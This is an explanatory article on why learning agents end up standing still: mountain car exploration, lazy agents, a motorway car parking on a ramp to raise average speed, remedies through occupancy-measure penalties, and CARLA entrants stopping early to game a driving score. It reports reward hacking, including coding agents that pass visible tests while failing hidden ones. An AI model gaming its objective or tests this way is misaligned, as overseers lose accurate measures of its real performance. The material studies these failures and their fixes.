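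More randomness doesn't necessarily help. *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020) reports that a standard learner got stuck at zero force if it missed the flag in the first several runs. Making its actions more variable didn't prevent this, and neither did entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for staying unpredictable. The paper's own method, which treats the neural network as a team of small agents that each explore, did escape. The paper attributes this to more sophisticated exploration, not just more of it.

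Under the car's equations of motion, one full swing near the bottom of the valley takes about 73 steps, so the car gains speed by pushing one way for about 36 steps and then the other way for about 36. If the agent picks each push independently, most of the pushes cancel out. Larger independent pushes still mostly cancel, and they lower the score more. This is probably why exploration that holds a direction for a while is much more likely to reach the flag.

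Another approach is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. *Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies* (2021) compares several such methods on the mountain car task. In three of them, the agent receives the larger of the real reward and the novelty bonus during exploration. The penalty for effort then has no effect wherever the bonus is positive, so the agent no longer has a reason to stay at the bottom while it explores.

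### Stuck on the ramp

Exploration alone seems to have led a simulated driver joining a motorway to stand still. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) trained the driver on a road modelled on a stretch of the I-80 in California. The reward penalised collisions, staying on the ramp and stopping unnecessarily. Even so, when the car slowed or stopped in heavy traffic during training, it could get stuck in what they call a "local extremum" and stay put after the other cars had moved on. The average reward dropped suddenly each time, as it did around the 200th and 900th episodes of one training run.

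The learner used *Boltzmann exploration*, which picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. A "temperature" controls how strongly it favours them. The temperature started at 50, which made the choices close to random, and gradually fell to 1. Köprülü and Yıldız credit this randomness with getting the car moving again, and the reward eventually recovered.

This case is easier to escape than the mountain car because a single decision to merge can take the car off the ramp and immediately end the penalty for staying there. However, the evidence that exploration caused the recovery is fairly weak, because the reward already punished waiting and the number of cars varied between 4 and 28 during training, partly to stop the learner from getting stuck in congestion. Any of these could have contributed.

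### Lazy agents

When several agents learn as a team, one may stop contributing while the others do the work. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the *lazy agent* problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They studied pairs of agents that receive a single team reward. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's experiments get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do less.

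One example is a two-player football team rewarded for each goal. If one player becomes the better scorer, the weaker player's shots lead to fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. With more practice, that player might have become good enough for the team to score more than it does with one active player.

A shared reward also doesn't show which agent earned it. If one agent delivers an object while the other stands in a corner, both receive the same points, so the idle agent is rewarded as if standing there had helped.

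More exploration by the idle agent would not solve this, since its exploration is what lowers the team's score. Sunehag and colleagues changed how the learner assigns credit instead. Their method estimates the team's future reward as a sum with one term per agent:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(what agent 1 has seen, what it does) + Q₂(what agent 2 has seen, what it does)

The learner adjusts both terms until their sum predicts the team's reward. Because each term depends only on one agent's observations and action, the learner tends to assign each reward to the term of the agent that caused it. Sunehag and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks in small mazes, with ten runs of each. It did much better than either a single learner controlling both agents or two agents learning separately from the team reward.

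It didn't always stop agents from becoming lazy. In a game called Fetch, the agents carry objects across a maze, and the team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. On the map with only one corridor, where the agents can easily block each other, one of them still became lazy. This stopped when both agents used the same network weights, so that whatever one learned, the other learned too. With shared weights and a label identifying each agent, the pair learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights caused problems in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

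Something similar happens with language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines a system called ReMA, in which two copies of the same model take turns under different instructions. One plans how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carries out the reasoning. During training, the reasoning agent increasingly left its turn blank or just repeated the planner's words. The researchers measured its influence by hiding its output from the model and checking how much the next step changed. This influence fell almost to zero as training went on.

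The pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 75.0 before training and 74.4 after. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 52.0, compared with 55.1 for a single agent trained alone. The two agents here shared weights from the start but had different instructions, so one could still learn to be idle in its role.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to ReMA's update rule, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both reach the right answer, they earn the same reward, but each turn counts for a half in the first and a sixth in the second. Other things being equal, training therefore reinforces each turn of the short conversation three times as strongly. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the rule favoured them.

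Instructing the agents not to give trivial answers raised the MATH500 score only to 75.6, and the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. The researchers then removed the division by turns, rewarded steps that influenced later ones, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. The average over the seven benchmarks rose to 58.4.

Each change improved the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The full system scored 52.3, compared with 50.6 without restarts, 47.9 with the division by turns restored, and 45.3 without the reward for influence. As in the mazes, better credit assignment helped more than encouraging activity.

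### How far exploration helps

The driving experiments in *CaRL* suggest that random noise in training can keep a search from settling on standing still, but that a better-designed reward makes the noise unnecessary. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars in the CARLA driving simulator with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They started with a common reward, taken from an earlier system called Roach, that adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation. A parked car that is well placed in its lane scores well on position and orientation and loses only on speed.

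PPO bases each update on a *mini-batch*, a sample of recorded driving steps. Larger samples make the updates less noisy. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch from 256 steps to 1,024, the average driving score (the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction) fell from 34 to 2. On many routes, the car had settled into not driving. One explanation they offer is that the noisier updates had helped the search escape this local optimum.

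With longer training, the car might have learned to do better than stand still. It had begun to accelerate by the end but had not yet learned to steer.

Jaeger and colleagues then replaced the reward with one based on route completion. A collision ends the run, and other infractions, such as speeding, reduce the car's reward while it commits them. They kept the extra penalty for a collision small, at 1 point against 100 for the full route, so that the car would not lose reward by starting to drive before it could drive well. With this reward, the larger mini-batch raised the score from 21 to 38. Like the per-metre reward in the corridor, the new reward rises from the first stretch of road the car covers, without falling first.

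With the Roach reward, some cars also learned to sit through green lights. The reward sets the ideal speed at a red light to zero, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time, so a car could collect more reward by staying still through the short green phase and waiting for the next red. In many training runs, the cars eventually stopped doing this without a change of reward. The finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably to catch the next red.

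Exploration can also produce unintended solutions. Dharna and colleagues describe how Batra and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid to walk as fast as possible. Their algorithm drew on novelty search, which favours behaviour that differs from what the search has already found, and it discovered a humanoid that moved forward without using its feet. Walking benchmarks usually restart the robot when its torso drops too low, which makes learning easier but also filters out unusual ways of moving that work.

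Some remedies described as exploration also change the objective. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) discusses a cautious planner that stalls at the edge of the area it can see. It proposes a bonus for the information gained by crossing the edge, a penalty that grows while the agent stands still, and a rule that commits the agent to several steps into the unknown. The commitment rule changes only how the agent explores, but the bonus and penalty change the score, so a policy that moves might beat standing still under the changed score and still lose to it under the original one. Mania and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by returning to the original reward for evaluation.

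Exploration can't help if inaction is the best policy under the objective, because it changes which policies the search tries but not their scores. If the corridor score counted only collisions, even a search that tried every possible policy would select standing still.

Better exploration can make inaction more likely. In the on-ramp example from *Correlated Proxies*, a learner that explored too little might never discover that parking the merging car maximises the objective, and would keep merging normally. Köprülü and Yıldız's driver, however, lost points for every step it spent on the ramp, so exploration led it to leave the ramp and rejoin the road.

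## Do stronger optimisers find the motionless solution more often?

As with exploration, the answer depends on why the agent is standing still. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find inaction if it is the best policy under the objective, and more likely to escape it if it is only a local optimum. The best-known evidence that stronger optimisation can lead to inaction comes from a simulated motorway.

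### Nine flawed objectives

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on proxy objectives and checked how well they did on the true objective as they became more powerful. In the four simulators they used, agents drove some of the cars on a motorway, tightened or relaxed social distancing rules during a Covid epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and played Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

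Of the nine proxies written for these simulators, four used the same quantities as the true objective but weighted them wrongly, for example by penalising sharp acceleration too little. Another four used different quantities, such as average speed instead of commute time. The ninth measured speed only near the merge.

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks they trained, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. The table shows the number of proxies for which larger networks did worse on the true objective.

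| Simulator | Proxies | True performance fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In four of the five cases, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, and the agent's behaviour became qualitatively different. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. It makes extrapolating from tests on small models unreliable, because those tests show little sign of the coming change. Three of the four sudden drops occurred in the traffic simulator, though, so the evidence for abruptness is narrower than it first appears.

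Other ways of making agents more capable could also lower the true score. Longer training on a Riverraid proxy that barely penalised jerky flying first raised the true score and then lowered it, even though larger networks had caused no trouble with that proxy. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true score while the proxy score stayed about the same. More testing for infections in the Covid simulator had a similar but weaker effect. In the traffic and Covid cases, the more capable agents were no better at the proxy, so they hadn't simply found a higher-scoring loophole.

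### How a parked car raises the average

The earlier on-ramp example, where average speed stands in for commute time, comes from this experiment. Smaller networks let the car on the ramp merge, which slows the motorway traffic slightly, while larger networks keep it stopped on the ramp.

A car that stays on the ramp can raise the average speed, as this invented example shows. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 30, and the average across all 20 is 19 × 30 ÷ 20 = 28.5.

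Over a 3-kilometre stretch, every driver's trip takes 120 seconds if the car merges. If the car parks instead, 19 drivers save 20 seconds each and one never arrives. The average time the 20 drivers have spent on their trips is then 275 seconds after an hour and 1,895 seconds after ten hours. If new cars keep replacing those that leave the motorway, the average speed is still 28.5 metres per second.

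With *n* cars on the motorway, parking one car raises the average if merging would slow the traffic by more than 1/(*n* + 1). That threshold is 5 per cent for 19 cars and 20 per cent for four. The slowdown from 30 to 25 is only 17 per cent, so on a quiet road with four cars, merging would score better on the same proxy. Cars stuck behind the parked one also count as zeros. In this example, the average drops below 25 once four cars are stuck on the ramp, so merging then scores better.

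It is odd that finding this policy took a large network, since a tiny one could make a car always brake, and merging is harder. The small networks could probably have represented this policy, but training didn't lead them to it. However, the policy can control several cars at once, so it may need some capacity to stop the ones on the ramp while others keep moving.

The sample was also small. For a separate test of detection software, Pan and colleagues assembled 23 policies trained on this proxy, leaving out ambiguous ones. One of the three researchers judged seven of them problematic based on their true scores.

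### A plane that stops at the start

One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". The true objective was the game's own score, which includes points for destroying enemies. Larger networks still improved both scores, because they generally flew better, survived much longer and collected points by passing checkpoints.

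Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the beginning of the level while the game keeps running. The plane survives without shooting, which earns a high pacifist reward, but it passes no checkpoints. Pan and colleagues describe this in two sentences and don't report how many agents did it or whether it was linked to network size. The bug is good evidence that a mostly well-behaved proxy can have a motionless solution, but it doesn't help settle whether stronger agents find such solutions more often.

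### A correlation that breaks

The car may have parked because average speed was a bad proxy from the start. Pan and colleagues checked this by running selected policies 30 times each and correlating the proxy scores with the true scores. Most proxies had a clear positive correlation, even where reward hacking occurred, and only the merge proxy had a negative one.

*Correlated Proxies* finds a positive correlation for the same proxy, measured over individual moments instead of whole runs and under a policy that imitates human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation no longer holds when a car does something human drivers rarely do, such as stopping on the ramp indefinitely.

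The paper builds its definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward (with correlation *r*) over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

The corridor example shows how a flawed objective can pass the correlation test. If all ten robots always walk to the exit, every run ends with ten arrivals. The runs then differ only in their collisions, so ranking them by collision count matches the designer's preferences exactly. The collision count becomes misleading only when some robots stay behind.

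Under the definition from Skalse and colleagues given earlier, almost any proxy that isn't a rescaled copy of the true reward is hackable if every possible policy counts. The newer definition is less strict, and it also excludes objectives that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. But whether a policy counts as reward hacking now depends on the base policy, so a motionless agent is not reward hacking if the base policy does worse than standing still.

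### Comparing where the agent spends its time

If the proxy is reliable only near ordinary behaviour, one remedy is to penalise the agent for departing from that behaviour. This is called *regularisation* to the base policy. Chatbot developers already do this when they train on human preferences, usually by measuring how differently the trained and base policies would act in the same situation.

*Correlated Proxies* instead compares policies by their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Two policies can make similar choices at every moment and still spend their time in very different situations.

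Suppose a human driver waiting on the ramp has a 10 per cent chance of merging each second. The driver waits 10 seconds on average, which is 10 per cent of a 100-second trip. In each second on the ramp, the human waits with probability 0.9 and a parked car with probability 1. Because of this small difference, the parked car spends all its time on the ramp, ten times the human share.

The paper measures the difference with the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which takes the ratio of the new policy's share to the base policy's share, subtracts 1, and averages the result over what the new policy does. This gives 1 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about 0.11, for the actions and 10 − 1 = 9 for time spent on the ramp. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 2.3 for time on the ramp, so it gives a smaller penalty for behaviour that is very rare under the base policy.

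Pan and colleagues had encountered the weakness of comparing actions when they tested detectors that measured how far a policy's actions differed from a trusted policy's. On the merge proxy, the two detectors that averaged this difference over a run scored 53 and 55 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A third, which used the range of the differences, scored 71 per cent.

*Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

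true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. If *r* is 0.5 and χ² is 9, the parked car would have to raise the proxy by more than 2.6 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The proof covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches, and the divergence is infinite for policies that leave them.

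The training method follows from the bound. It maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A realistic simulator has too many situations to tabulate, so a second neural network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Its output estimates the ratio between the two policies' shares.

### Results on the motorway

*Correlated Proxies* reports the following true rewards, in thousands, for the traffic simulator. Each is the median of five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

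| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on occupancy | −1.15 |
| True objective | −0.93 |

Optimising the proxy alone made the true reward about 25 times worse than the base policy's. Training began from the base policy, which could already merge, so the policy learned to park the car during training rather than starting out motionless.

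Both penalties prevented this, and the penalty on actions worked almost as well as the penalty on occupancy. The difference was much larger in the insulin simulator, where the best penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6, while the best penalty on occupancy gave −47.6.

The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal in traffic. These are the results with the chi-squared divergence:

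| λ | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −60.43 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | −62.01 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | −50.84 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | −1.29 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | −1.70 | −1.85 |

Doubling λ from 0.00001 to 0.00002 let the occupancy penalty keep the typical run from failing, although results still varied very widely between runs. The action penalty needed to be several times stronger. A penalty that is too weak is far worse than one that is too strong, since both methods still beat the base policy at the highest λ.

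The paper picked the best λ using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy can't do. But its theory offers some guidance by setting λ to √(1 − *r*²) times the proxy's standard deviation, which was 0.0002 in traffic. A designer who assumed a very weak correlation between the proxy and the true reward would therefore have chosen a λ near 0.0002 and avoided the solution in which the car stays parked.

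### A base policy that already moves

The method needs a base policy that makes progress. For the motorway, *Correlated Proxies* trained one to imitate a standard model of human driving. If the base policy for the corridor kept every robot still, there would be no collisions and no arrivals. Neither reward would vary, so their correlation would be undefined, and the penalty would keep the robots at the entrance. The method is therefore little help for a robot that has not yet learned to walk.

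Penalising divergence from a base policy can also fail when the base policy does only part of the job. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any value of λ would make a good policy score higher than both a cautious base policy and a reward-hacking one. They tried four small grid worlds with two ways of deriving the policies and two divergences. In 9 of these 16 combinations, no value of λ worked in any of ten training runs. When the good policy is far from the base policy, a penalty strong enough to stop the hacking also blocks the improvement.

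*Correlated Proxies* had reported good results in one of these grid worlds, where a robot waters tomatoes. But its base policy there came from training on the true objective, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step, so it was already close to the policy the designer wanted.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent predicts how its behaviour would change and rejects the experience if the new behaviour would score worse under its current estimate of reward. They warn that this fails when the agent already values the wrong thing. It would probably fail in the merge, because an agent that has learned to value average speed would score parking highly.

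### Later work on the same merge

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reused the traffic, Covid and insulin simulators. They found that policies trained with the occupancy penalty still visited some situations the base policy never reached. In theory the penalty in those situations should be enormous, but the discriminator was trained too little to recognise them. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits.

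Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. These policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the original method. However, the worst-case scores exclude runs that entered unfamiliar situations, and the paper reports the time spent in those situations separately. A run in which the car parks where no human driver stops could be excluded for this reason, so the worst-case score alone would not rule out that behaviour.

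Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) changed the proxy in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, has a judge compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to the proxy from the judge's answers. If the proxy ranked two runs the wrong way round, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run, which at the merge would be the one with the parked car.

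In traffic, the method matched but did not clearly beat the best competing method, which learned a reward from preferences alone. The results average three training runs, and the judge was a program that knew the true reward, so human judges might do worse. The method still matched or beat its competitors when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so the reference policy's contrast with the parked car matters more than how well it drives.

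Another repair is to add a penalty for the missing waiting time. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller that regulates how cars enter a motorway from a ramp. Its reward adds up traffic speeds and subtracts a penalty for the length of the queue on the ramp, plus a much heavier one as the queue nears the ramp's capacity. Adding up a queue's length over time gives the total time that cars spend waiting in it, so the queue penalty restores much of what average speed leaves out.

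Researchers don't always agree on which objective is the true one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the average speed of all vehicles as the ground-truth reward in a merging task, so a parked car that raises the average counts as a success. For the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and cost as the true objective, and *Correlated Proxies* swapped them.

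### Does more capability make it worse?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless designers took countermeasures. More recent evidence from language models is mixed and concerns other kinds of reward hacking, not motionless agents.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports the idea of a threshold. In its test environment, visible hacking appeared only once a model could predict what the flawed evaluator would accept. The measure of hacking was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less, particularly with a better reward. Even in the best case, a model with 32 billion parameters hacked at a rate of 11.9 per cent.

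*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined model ability and search length separately. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but more rounds of search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

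The gap is an imperfect measure of gaming, because a weak model that fails to connect the features will also have one, even without gaming the tests. This may explain part of the advantage of stronger models, but not why the gap sometimes grew as the same agent kept searching. Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer search gives agents more chances to find solutions that satisfy only the visible tests.

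Stronger optimisers are more likely to find the motionless solution when standing still has a higher proxy score than the best known moving policy. For the Humanoid and the mountain car, moving well scores higher, so better search leads away from standing still. At the merge, the parked car has the higher proxy score, so more optimisation makes the car more likely to stay on the ramp.

Network size is only a rough guide to which policy a search will reach. A larger network may help an agent find a motionless optimum, as at the merge, or learn the skill that makes moving worthwhile, as in Riverraid. A designer therefore can't assume that a larger model will move sensibly because a small one does, and a small model that stands still may start moving as it gets better at the task.

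## How did a driving benchmark come to reward cars for stopping early?

The CARLA Autonomous Driving Leaderboard, a public contest for self-driving software run in the CARLA simulator, multiplies each car's safety score by its progress, so a car that never moves gets zero. But under version 2.0, one leading entry could get its best score by driving about a tenth of the route and then stopping for good.

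### How the driving score works

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as the percentage of it completed multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that covers 80 per cent of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. The contest ranks entries by their average score over all routes.

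Because the factors multiply, repeated infractions soon wipe out the score. Ten collisions with vehicles leave 0.6 per cent of it.

This mattered less when routes were short. In the first version of the contest, cars drove 1 to 2 kilometres and faced six types of traffic scenario. Zimmerlin (2024), a contestant, reports in the master's thesis *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* that the best scores rose from under 10 in 2020 to nearly 80 in 2023. Version 2.0 lengthened the routes to about 10 kilometres and introduced 38 harder scenarios, such as merging onto motorways and passing roadworks through oncoming traffic. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SimLingo* that one of the leading methods from the first version dropped from 66.32 points to 0.58 when they ran it unchanged on the second.

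### Where the score peaks

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop. They assumed that infractions happen at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies the penalty by the same factor, I. On a route of L kilometres, a car that completes a fraction x of it can expect a score of about

100 · x · I^(xL)

Every extra metre adds the same amount to route completion, but it also shrinks the whole score by a fixed proportion. Near the start, the gain is larger, since going from 100 to 200 metres doubles the completion. Further on, each metre adds relatively little, and the loss takes over. The two balance at

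x = −1 / (L · ln I)

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own car. With L = 10.295 kilometres, the expected score peaks at x = 0.115, or 1.18 kilometres. It is about 4.2 there, compared with about 0.02 if the car drove the whole route.

The best stopping distance in kilometres is −1/ln I, whatever the length of the route. A car with the same infraction rate therefore scores best by finishing a 1-kilometre route, but by stopping after 1.18 kilometres on a route of 10 or 100.

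Stopping early raises a car's score whenever the score peaks before the end of the route, which on these routes happens when I is below e^(−1/L), or 0.907. A car reaches that threshold with about two vehicle collisions in 10 kilometres. At the threshold, the penalty at the finish is 1/e, or 0.37, so under this formula any car that would score less than 37 by finishing would score higher by stopping early. The highest score in the 2024 contest was 6.87. Even PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, had an average penalty of 0.44 on the contest's public validation routes.

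The formula overstates how much driving on lowers the score, because it applies the penalty to the average number of infractions. Suppose a car has no collisions on one route and ten on another. The formula would use the average of five collisions and give a score of 7.8, but the car's actual scores are 100 and 0.6, which average 50.3. Allowing for chance also moves the best stopping point. If all the penalties came from vehicle collisions that happened at random at the same overall rate, the expected score would peak at 5.4 after about 1.5 kilometres. Driving to the end would still score only about 0.1.

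### What the contestants did

The driving system that Zimmerlin and colleagues entered, TransFuser++, is a neural network trained by *imitation learning*, meaning it learns to copy recorded driving by an expert, here PDM-Lite. This training never uses the driving score, so it doesn't reward the network for stopping early. The researchers added a separate rule that sets the car's target speed to zero after a fixed distance.

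They tested the rule on the 20 validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres. These are averages over three evaluations:

| Car | Route completed (%) | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Drives on, no training in the test town | 50.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Stops early, no training in the test town | 10.91 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

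Stopping early raised the score about fivefold for the first car and more than threefold for the second, but Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that neither car drove any better.

For the contest, the team set the stopping distance at 1.5 kilometres instead of the theoretical 1.18. Zimmerlin explains that early results suggested the secret test routes had fewer scenarios per kilometre than the validation routes. The team came second in the main track, where cars use only their sensors, and first in a track that also allows a detailed map.

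The winner of the main track also stopped early. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe a car that drives a set distance and then waits until its steering is almost straight before it stops, so that it doesn't halt in the middle of a junction where others might hit it. They submitted versions with different stopping distances to the official test server:

| Stopping distance (metres) | Driving score |
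|---|---|
| 1,300 | 3.93 |
| 1,800 | 4.49 |
| 2,100 | 6.87 |
| 2,400 | 6.35 |

Renz and colleagues submitted the last two versions three times each and got averages of 5.87 and 5.8. The results are noisy, so this is not a clear difference. The jump from 1,300 metres to 2,100 looks more reliable, but they don't report repeat runs for the shorter distance.

Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that every good entry used some form of early stopping, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none completed more than 18.1 per cent of the route on average. But low completion is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because a car can also fall short by crashing, leaving the route or getting stuck. In their own tests, UniAD, an older system, completed only 1.42 per cent of the validation routes without any stopping rule.

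CARLA's organisers had noticed the practice too. When they announced a new version of the contest, they said participants had worked out over time that it was best not to attempt the full route. In the organisers' view, participants were looking for "the best possible moment to stop" and were no longer trying to improve their cars.

In the motorway merge, a learning algorithm arrived at the strategy of staying parked, whereas here researchers worked out the early stop themselves by analysing the score and trying different distances. Their software could have kept driving, but the flaw in the score gave them a reason to make it stop.

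### The blocked-car rule

A car can end its run early by stopping. If it takes no action for 180 seconds of simulated time, CARLA ends the route and starts the next one. The car keeps the completion and penalty it had when it stopped.

The rule exists because cars get stuck behind crashed vehicles, and without a cut-off a single stuck car could hold up the evaluation. But Zimmerlin notes that being blocked adds nothing to the infraction penalty, and his team used the cut-off to end drives early. Once their car had driven its 1.5 kilometres, it stood still until the timeout.

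Those three minutes still carry some risk. In one failure that Zimmerlin and colleagues describe, a pedestrian walks into their stationary car and the simulator records a collision. That risk is probably small compared with the risk of driving another 9 kilometres.

The contest also penalized cars for driving too slowly compared with nearby traffic, but CARLA applied this penalty each time a car completed a quarter of the route, so a car that stopped after a tenth of the route never received it.

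Adding a penalty for getting blocked would not have solved the problem. A penalty equal to the one for running a red light would have lowered the peak score from 4.2 to 3.0, still far above the 0.02 for finishing. The best stopping distance would have stayed the same, because the penalty would have multiplied the score by the same factor wherever the car stopped.

### Two ways to repair the score

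Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre rather than their total. Their *normalised driving score* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by *I*, the average penalty factor for each kilometre driven. At a steady infraction rate, the score is about 100 · *x* · *I*, where *x* is the fraction of the route completed, so it rises linearly until the car finishes. When *I* = 0.43, a car that finishes scores 43, while one that stops after 1.18 kilometres scores 4.9.

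This change raises everyone's scores. To bring them back to roughly their old range, the team multiplied each penalty factor by 0.2, so a vehicle collision counts as 0.12 instead of 0.6. Zimmerlin then tested the contest car on the validation routes with and without a stop after 1 kilometre. Stopping raised the original score from 0.70 to 4.81 but lowered the normalised one from 5.02 to 0.98.

CARLA chose a different repair for Leaderboard 2.1, which it introduced in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps the multiplication by route completion but calculates the penalty as

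1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for how serious they are. The coefficients make a first infraction cost about as much as it did before:

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty after one in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
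| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

After that, the two formulas give different results. Ten vehicle collisions leave 0.6 per cent of the score under the old formula and 12.5 per cent under the new one.

If infractions add k to the sum for every kilometre, the expected score is roughly 100 · x / (1 + kLx), which keeps rising until the end of the route, however large k is. For a car with 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre, equivalent to I = 0.43, stopping after 1.18 kilometres gives about 4.9 points and finishing gives about 7.7. Finishing now scores higher than stopping early, but driving nearly nine times as far earns only 1.6 times the points.

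### A route that gets harder

Both repairs work if infractions are spread evenly along the route, but real routes have easy and difficult stretches. In an invented example, a car would complete the first half of a 10-kilometre route without infractions but hit several vehicles in the second half. If it stops halfway, it scores 50 under every version of the formula. The table shows its score if it finishes.

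| Collisions in the second half | Leaderboard 2.0 | Leaderboard 2.1 | Normalised, original factors | Normalised, factors × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 90.3 | 65.4 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 | 81.5 | 42.8 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 5.1 |

Under Leaderboard 2.1, as under 2.0, a car scores better by stopping halfway if it would have two or more collisions in the second half. Under the normalised score with the original factors, it can have many more collisions before stopping halfway becomes better, but with the reduced factors that Zimmerlin and colleagues used in their tests, it can have only three.

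The incentive to stop early in 2.1 is strongest for a good car near the end of its route. A car that has driven 90 per cent of the way without an infraction has 90 points. Finishing the route would give it 100 if it hits nothing and 58.8 if it hits one vehicle. If those are the only two possibilities, stopping gives a higher expected score when the chance of a collision is more than about one in four.

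CARLA's statement that early stopping "will no longer be valid" is therefore too strong. Contestants had programmed their cars to stop after a fixed distance, and the new formula removes the reason to do so when danger is evenly spread. A car could still gain by stopping before a stretch it is likely to handle badly. That is harder to exploit, because the test routes are secret and the car would have to detect the danger in time.

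The normalised score has a different weakness on short routes. On a 150-metre route, one vehicle collision counts as 6.7 per kilometre. With the original factors, a car that finishes after one collision would score about 3 instead of 60.

### How researchers report scores now

CARLA no longer has a single driving score that readers can compare across papers. Even on the same routes, the score depends on the formula and on whether the car stopped early.

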